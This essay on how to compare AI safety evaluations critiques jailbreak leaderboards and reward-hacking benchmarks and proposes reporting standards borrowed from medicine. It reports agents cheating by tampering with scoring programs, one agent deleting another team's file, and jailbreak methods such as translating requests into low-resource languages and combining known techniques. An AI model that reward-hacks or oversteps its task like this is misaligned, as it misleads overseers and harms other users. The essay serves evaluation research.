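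Tests that seem to report the same outcome may measure different things. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, concludes that researchers have not agreed on what counts as a successful attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and counted successes on three open models in two ways. A keyword rule gave an average attack success rate of 96.0%, and an AI grader with a detailed scoring guide gave 2.7%. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two other attacks. A meta-analysis that pooled a keyword result with an AI grader's result would average two different quantities, even if both papers called them attack success rates.

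τ² cannot separate these causes. As DerSimonian and Laird point out, it includes both real variation in the effect and the biases of individual studies. In medicine, a large τ² may mean that a drug works better in some patients. Between safety tests, it may mean only that one team used a poor grader.

### Results that never appear

Favourable results are more likely to be published than unfavourable ones, and pooling the published results does not correct for this. If 100 teams compare the same two equally safe models, each with a standard error of 0.3, and publish only when they find a ratio above 1.5, about nine results will appear. Their pooled ratio will be about 1.7, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 2.1. I² will probably be 0%, because the results that disagreed were not published. Close agreement between published tests therefore does not rule out publication bias.

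In AI, it is sometimes clear which results are missing. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists three systems, one each from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that met its criteria for inclusion but have no grade. The providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. For the jailbreak version, MLCommons published results without naming any system, so readers cannot use them to compare developers. CAISI found that Z.ai had published no results for GLM-5.2 on safeguards or agent security. An analyst pooling developers' own results on these topics would have nothing from Z.ai to include, and should not treat the missing results as evidence of either good or bad performance.

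Selection also occurs within papers, as when a jailbreak study reports only an attack's best setting. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) criticises this practice. It reports tests of an attack called PAIR on the small model Mistral 7B with three system prompt templates. The best template succeeded on 69% of prompts, and the average over the three was well below that. At least one of the three succeeded on 88% of prompts. A meta-analysis that used the best figure for one model and an average figure for another would find a difference even if the models were identical.

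Medical researchers look for missing trials with a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, and a gap on one side suggests that some are missing. The plot is of little use with only five tests. Registering tests in advance works better, because outsiders can then see which results never appeared.

When the models are still available, testing them afresh with one protocol usually gives better evidence than a meta-analysis of old results. *HELM Safety* took this approach. Medical researchers seldom have this option because repeating a trial takes years and new patients, whereas running two models on ten benchmarks may take only days.

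### When not to pool

*EvalSafetyGap*, the largest recent review in this area, covers work up to June 2026 and included 373 studies from 2,734 records. It computed no pooled effect across incompatible outcomes, and avoided comparing numbers from different papers when their protocols measured different estimands. It also did not count the studies for and against each claim. Instead, it examined whether several studies found the same problem under comparable conditions, and which protocol details could explain disagreements.

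That was clearly right for a review whose subjects ranged from leaked test questions to reward hacking (raising a measured score without doing the intended task). It doesn't follow that no group of safety tests can be pooled. *EvalSafetyGap* also lists what a safety protocol has to specify, and the list works well as a check before pooling:

- which behaviours count as violations
- what access the attacker has
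- how many attempts are allowed and when they stop
- who grades the answers and how they treat partial compliance
- how often the system refuses harmless requests
- which version of the model ran, with which system prompt, sampling settings and tools

A difference in any of these can mean that two rates with the same name measure different quantities. Open-ended red teaming, in which people search freely for failures, also fails the check. It is good at finding problems, but without a sampling plan it doesn't estimate how common they are, so there is no rate to pool.

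Pooling is worthwhile when the tests match on all these points and differ mainly in their prompts or in who ran them. If four institutes each run a small hijacking test with the same rules, and each finds a ratio near 3 with a standard error of 0.6 on the log scale, no single result excludes a ratio of 1, but the pooled interval of 1.7 to 5.4 does. Small differences in procedure are also acceptable if τ is too small to affect the decision.

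Analysts should not pool results when the tests concern different harms, when the ratios point in opposite directions for a known reason, or when one test has an identifiable fault. Averaging a faulty result with sound ones makes the fault harder to see. In the invented example, a company that wants an email agent needs the hijacking ratios of 12 and 4, and should not be reassured by the 0.8 from a test of direct requests. A table of the five results, with each test's violation rates and settings, would be more useful to it than the pooled ratio of 2.8.

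## What a defensible comparison must report, applied to current leaderboards

Two models' violation rates can differ because of the prompts, the grader, the number of attempts or the settings. Readers can rule out these explanations only if the testers publish enough about each. Eleven items cover the problems most likely to change a result:

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The estimand: which behaviour, requests and users or attackers, and whether refusing harmless requests counts as a failure | Without it, nobody can tell which decision the result is relevant to |
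| Model versions and test dates | Providers change models and filters without changing the name |
| Every model's configuration, including filters | A filter on one side can produce the whole gap |
| Where the prompts came from, and which models helped to write or select them | Prompts that once broke a particular model make that model look worse |
| The grader's error rates on each model | A grader can misjudge one model's style of answer more than another's |
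| Attempts per prompt, and how hard the testers attacked each model | More attempts shrink the ratio between two models and can reverse their order |
| Each model's rate, beside any ratio | "Ten times" can mean 50% against 5% or 0.1% against 0.01% |
| Intervals that allow for repeated runs of one scenario | A few scenarios can decide a ranking, however many runs there are |
| Results by category, and the weights behind any total | Other weights can put another model first |
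| Results under at least one other plausible setting | Models with similar scores often change places |
| The tester's funding, customers and past work with the developers | Readers can't see every choice a tester makes, so they have to trust some of them |

Reporting most of these items takes almost no extra work, because testers already have the versions, settings and category results in their logs. Checking the grader takes more work because people have to label answers, and testing alternative settings requires extra runs.

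### Existing guidance for AI tests

No single standard for AI evaluations appears to cover the whole list. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) recommends how to design, run and report safety tests. It acknowledges that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, the company means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

Anthropic also says a safety test should measure the severity of harms. A plain violation rate does not, so testers who follow this definition need to weight violations by severity or report the worst harms separately. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers applying for grants to state exactly what counts as a pass or a fail and to count needless refusals as failures. This matches the first item in the table.

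A developer can easily keep the prompts, grader and settings the same when it compares a new model with its own previous one. This is harder when the models come from different developers, so the items on configuration, grader errors and interests matter more in those comparisons.

Other guidance covers parts of the list. The international network of government institutes mentioned earlier advises on sample sizes and consistent grading. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, including a published conflict-of-interest policy. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls the measurement science of AI safety relatively immature.

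### What medicine asks for

Medicine has had similar tools for much longer. STROBE is a 22-item checklist for reporting observational studies. It also fits safety tests well, even though these are experiments, because closed models come with their provider's settings, much as patients come with their habits. Under STROBE, researchers should report how they measured each variable in each group, how they addressed confounding and who funded the study. They should also report results before and after adjustment, with confidence intervals, and absolute risks where these help.

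PRISMA is a 27-item checklist for systematic reviews. Its best-known part is a diagram showing how many studies the reviewers found, how many they excluded, and why. A leaderboard could include a similar diagram for models and benchmarks, so readers would know whether a developer had forbidden testing or the testers had dropped a benchmark after seeing the results.

STROBE and PRISMA cover only reporting, so a badly biased study can satisfy every item. Reviewers use GRADE to rate how much confidence a result deserves, on four levels from high to very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating for bias, imprecision, inconsistent results, publication bias or indirectness, meaning that the study differed from the situation people care about. A staged scenario that a model recognises as a test is a clear case of indirectness.

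GRADE rates the evidence for each outcome separately. The same approach would improve leaderboards, because the evidence about jailbreaks may be strong while the evidence about cheating is weak.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

A missing item should weaken the claim that testers make, but it needn't stop them from publishing. Three common wordings need very different amounts of evidence:

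| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Had a lower violation rate on this test" | Named versions and settings, both rates, and an interval for the difference that excludes zero |
| "Is safer for this use" | Also prompts and settings that resemble the use, a grader checked on both models, and a similar result under other settings that these users might choose |
| "Is safer" | Also the same order for every important kind of harm, or under any reasonable weights, in all common configurations |

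The last wording will rarely fit a comparison between leading models, because their ranking often changes from one kind of harm to another. Developers and journalists use it anyway, often with evidence that supports only the first wording.

### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched on July 29, 2026, ranks four models by the cost of breaking their safeguards. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources. Software combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced attacker designed 500 more. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per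 domain and dropped it if it worked on fewer than four.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

This is the most thoroughly documented of the three comparisons. It gives versions, test weeks, reasoning levels, the origin of the requests and the full cost formula. The 1,000 attacks are a random sample of the more than 100 million valid combinations of the techniques, and sampling from a defined population like this is rare in safety testing. By the rule of three, fewer than about 0.3% of those combinations are universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with an estimated 6.3% for Grok and 1.8% for Gemini.

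FAR.AI first screened the two winners, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at medium reasoning effort and the other two models at high. It expects more reasoning to make a model harder to jailbreak. If so, the lower setting put the winners at a disadvantage.

FAR.AI also checked its grader, which used GPT-5.4-mini, against human labels on 600 answers. People found no successful jailbreaks in random samples of 100 answers each from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the grader probably missed few failures by these models. But the leaderboard ranks newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only one of the four ranked models that was part of the check.

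For Gemini and the older Grok 4.3, Timm and colleagues report that the grader missed about 24% of real jailbreaks. That figure doesn't apply to the full test, because they chose roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers. Of the 206 unflagged answers, 58 (28%) were real jailbreaks. If the same proportions held in the full test and the grader flagged only a fifth of the answers, it would have missed over half of the real jailbreaks. Grok and Gemini may therefore be even easier to break than the table shows, which would widen the gap.

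The dollar figures are less certain than the order. The $58 for Grok is what FAR.AI spent on random attacks divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. A more careful formula estimates what an attacker would pay to find and confirm one reliable jailbreak, and discounts near-duplicates. It gives $102 to $206 for Grok in the four domains where random search found any, and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Without the cheap screening, the ranges rise to $719–$954 for Grok and $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini. Grok is the cheapest to break under every formula and Gemini the next cheapest, but the ratio between them varies.

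The choice of domain matters more. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, so an agency that cared only about biological weapons would see a tie. FAR.AI's public summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), nevertheless states that an attack costing $58 drew harmful information out of Grok in every domain.

The same summary calls the top of the ranking a floor, not "a clean bill of health". FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to their target, and its cost measure doesn't account for how many harmless requests a model refuses. The results support a middle-strength claim that in July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as their companies served them to developers, were much easier to jailbreak with known techniques than the other two. All four companies have since released new models, so a buyer in December needs newer results.

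### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026. The index combines four public evaluations with a new test of common jailbreaking techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). A model's score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with refusals counting for more.

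The index has several good features. A model can't get the top score by refusing everything, and the harmless requests concern the same types of harm as the harmful ones. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as child abuse and weapons of mass destruction, which avoids most disputes about whether a request is harmful. Artificial Analysis lists what it left out, including bias, manipulation and privacy.

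The main difficulty is the configuration. The company tests proprietary models through their developers' own interfaces, with whatever filters run there, and runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. CAISI used much the same arrangement for GLM-5.2, and here too a gap between a closed and an open model may come from the filters instead of the training. (A filter may also block some harmless requests, which would lower the closed model's score.)

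Artificial Analysis explains that the tests simulate how a motivated actor could use each model. The setup is reasonable for that purpose, because somebody who downloads a model to misuse it won't add a filter. If anything, it overstates the safety of open models, since such a person could also edit the weights to remove refusals.

But the company also wants the index to help people choose models for their own uses. A bank that runs an open model behind a good filter might be as well protected as with a closed one, and the index would mislead the bank. Testing the open models a second time with a standard, freely available filter would solve much of this problem. Testing closed models without their filters is harder, because outsiders usually can't switch the filters off. The company checks whether the interface or the model made each refusal, which helps, but this can't show how the model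 would have answered the requests that a filter blocked.

A high score supports a claim about the developer's whole service if the model is closed, but only about the weights if it is open.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, also launched on December 1, covers 17 benchmarks. The reward hacking benchmark, which got the most attention, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. In another case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a file that another team was using.

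On its own pages, Gray Swan gives GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 0.8%, the average over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports more of the results:

| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
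| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These percentages are shares of runs. Faisal describes them as shares of scenarios, but 0.8% of 25 scenarios would be a fifth of one scenario. Gray Swan ran every variant of a scenario five times and averaged the results over the scenarios.

The highest rate is 78 times the lowest, a difference of 62 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash would still be far worse even if the results were much less independent than the number of runs suggests. If every run of a scenario ended the same way, the test would have only 25 independent results, and the margin of error would be about 19 points. If all the scenarios in each of the 11 environments also ended alike, the margin would be roughly 29 points.

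The ratio is much less certain. Suppose Astra always cheats in one kind of situation that makes up a tenth of all such tasks. A set of 25 scenarios has a 7% chance of containing none of these, and the true ratio would then be about 6. The middle of the table is uncertain too. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over the best Gemini 4 model, at 8.0%, may be due to chance. All the models were tested on the same scenarios, so a paired analysis might show whether it is.

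Other settings could change the rates a good deal. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles under three sets of instructions. Increasingly strict warnings against cheating cut the average rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning. A ranking under one set of instructions may therefore not hold under another. Rates also depend heavily on the task. Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs but in 34% of runs on the tempting task that peralice used to study test recognition.

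The tracker's benchmarks also count attempts differently. The rates for chemical and biological misuse are for a single attempt, but the 94.3% rate that Faisal reports for planted instructions on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL allows 15 attempts. If attempts are independent, that corresponds to a single-attempt rate of at least about 17%.

Gray Swan publishes free data for each model and environment, so readers can reweight the results if they consider deleting a colleague's file worse than fooling a scoring program. It also keeps a public log of changes. But the test items are private, so outsiders can't judge whether a scenario is fair.

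Press coverage overstated the results. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, added in the headline that open models fared worst, but the two worst models on reward hacking were closed. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, limited the claim to cheating, reporting that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to do it. However, the article's summary line asked whether this was "The end of reward hacking?" A low rate on 25 staged scenarios can't show that reward hacking has ended. The results also don't show that OpenAI's models are safer in general, since Google's newest models were among the best at resisting planted instructions.

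### Who tests, and who pays them

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This standard is hard to meet in a field where much of the money and expertise comes from AI companies. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports widespread questions about the field's independence as OpenAI and Anthropic expand their work with outside testers.

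Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* is a good model of disclosure. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, reports that in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue as donations from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, and that it has done no paid evaluations. Readers may still wonder whether Transluce would be hard on Anthropic, but they know to check its evaluations for that bias.

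All three leaderboards have connections to companies whose models they cover or may cover:

- FAR.AI found weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and helped OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce them, according to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025).
- Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind its index with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make AI models.
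- Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks.

Loyalty aside, FAR.AI's earlier work could have affected its ranking because OpenAI and Anthropic may have repaired the kinds of weakness that FAR.AI knows how to find. Their models would then do better on FAR.AI's attacks than on somebody else's. Gray Swan's results are a rough check. In a single attempt, attackers got help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and from Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. OpenAI is ahead here too, but by much less than in FAR.AI's ranking. However, Gray Swan tested newer models and used a different measure, so the gap may be smaller simply because Google has improved its safeguards.

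A connection doesn't prove bias. Gray Swan published Nemotron's 94.3% despite its work with Nvidia.

### Whether the demands are too strict

Critics can object that a long list of requirements delays warnings. If a tester finds that a popular model explains how to make a nerve agent, the public shouldn't have to wait while people label hundreds of answers from its rivals.

That warning doesn't need a comparison, though, because a reproducible failure is enough to show that a model has a problem. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting such failures and a centre that would pass the reports on to every affected developer, since a flaw in one model often exists in others. That system isn't in place yet, and *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers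 still have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks.

Careful comparisons needn't take long either. FAR.AI ran its last round of tests in the week of July 13 and launched the leaderboard on July 29, with uncertainty intervals, a check of the grader and an analysis of how its assumptions affected the costs. Smaller teams would probably need more time, but still only weeks.

A more serious objection is that strict requirements reward secrecy. Developers of closed models reveal little about their filters, and some forbid benchmarking. If testers had to fully describe every configuration before publishing, the least open companies would escape comparison.

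Testers should therefore be required to report only what they know. They can report that they used a company's public interface on a certain date, that its filters are unknown, and that the result holds for that service. They can also list the companies that refused. Developers of closed models would still gain some advantage from secrecy, because they decide which configurations outsiders can test, while anyone can test an open model in its weakest configuration.

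Critics can also point out that large gaps need less adjustment. Under GRADE, reviewers can usually raise their confidence in an observational result by one level if the risk ratio is above 2 and by two levels if it is above 5, as long as no serious bias could explain the result. When 385 of 500 attacks succeed on one model and none succeed on another, readers don't need a precise interval or a debate about category weights.

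The condition about bias matters because some faults can produce a gap of any size. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. They argue that the difference between models is too large for this to change the comparison, but size alone doesn't establish that. If jailbreaks made most of Grok's answers technically wrong, very few of the 385 attacks would still give useful help on 75% of the requests. Their better argument is that, according to recent research, more capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken.

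Testers who find a large gap and need to give an urgent warning can therefore leave out the refinements, but they should still check for faults that affect every run of one model. They should report the versions, the settings and both rates, and have people read a few dozen answers from each model. For a gap like CAISI's 94% against 8%, that might take a day. Comparing models as close as Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon, at 4.1% and 8.0%, requires everything on the list.
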